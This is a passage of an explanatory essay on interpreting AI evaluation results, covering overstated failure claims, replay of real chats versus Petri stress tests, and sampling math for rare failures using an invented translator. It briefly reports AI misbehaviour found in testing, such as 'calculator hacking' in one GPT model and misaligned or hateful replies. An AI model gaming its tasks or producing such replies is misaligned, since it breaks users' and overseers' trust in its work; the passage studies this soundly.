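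One cause was reliance on old results. When researchers introduced Adversarial SQuAD, the reading test with misleading sentences, in 2017, the strongest system they tested scored 39 out of 100 on one version of it. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, which came out in 2018. Such delays matter because models can improve quickly. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, and a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

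Another cause was the way people built the tests. If a model makes any mistakes at all, somebody can collect them into a set on which it scores zero. That score shows that the builders succeeded in finding mistakes, but doesn't measure how capable the model is. Bowman adds that a careful person could score zero too. People often disagree about the right answer for good reasons, so someone could build a test from only the questions on which that person disagreed with the majority.

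Exaggerating failures causes problems. A company that finds a system useful every day is unlikely to believe researchers who call it useless, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias or other harm. Society may also prepare too little for more capable systems if experts keep understating what current ones can do. Bowman also criticises a prominent 2018 paper for overstating how close machine translation had come to human quality.

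Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. For the invented translator, the developers would give the version they tested, mention any stronger translation models, and explain that they chose sentences with dollar amounts because of a user's report. This takes two or three sentences and would prevent most of the manager's misunderstandings.

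A fault found in an old model may still exist in newer ones. Bowman expects developers to preserve successes, but not failures, from one generation of models to the next. That is generally reasonable, with exceptions. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the real rate of hateful content more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The best response to an old result is usually to run the same cases on a current model, which takes little work with a small set.

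Broad collections of targeted tests may support a conclusion about the model as a whole. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool that generates conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

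This agreement is surprising because one method used ordinary chats and the other used deliberate stress tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something general about how safe a model is. Alternatively, common faults such as making things up may determine much of the Petri score, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which alone would produce some agreement. Whatever the explanation, the result doesn't justify ranking models on a set of 100 sentences about dollar amounts, because Petri covers many kinds of misbehaviour.

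### Why rare, severe failures still need deliberate tests

Even if targeted tests are poor guides to ordinary use, random samples alone are not enough, mainly because they seldom contain the rarest failures, some of which are the most harmful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of replay in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

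Replaying old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool or feature that users didn't have at the time. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using replay alongside stress tests, not instead of them.

Deliberate tests create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 to the invented translator contains a medicine dose, and the translator changes 5% of doses. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one dose and have only a 5% chance of revealing an error. A challenge set of 100 sentences with doses would reveal about five errors, with less than a 1% chance of revealing none.

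As with the dollar amounts, the developers can multiply this failure rate by the share of requests that contain a dose, to get about five wrong doses per 100,000 requests. This works only if the test sentences are about as difficult as the ones users send, so the developers should take the test sentences from the log where they can. The calculation is less useful for a situation that has never occurred, because nobody knows how often it will.

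A rare failure can also be a reason to restrict how a company uses an otherwise good model. Five wrong doses in 100,000 requests would hardly affect the translator's average score, and the translator might still be the best product available for invoices and messages between friends. The company could keep selling it for those purposes and block the translation of prescriptions until it fixes the fault.
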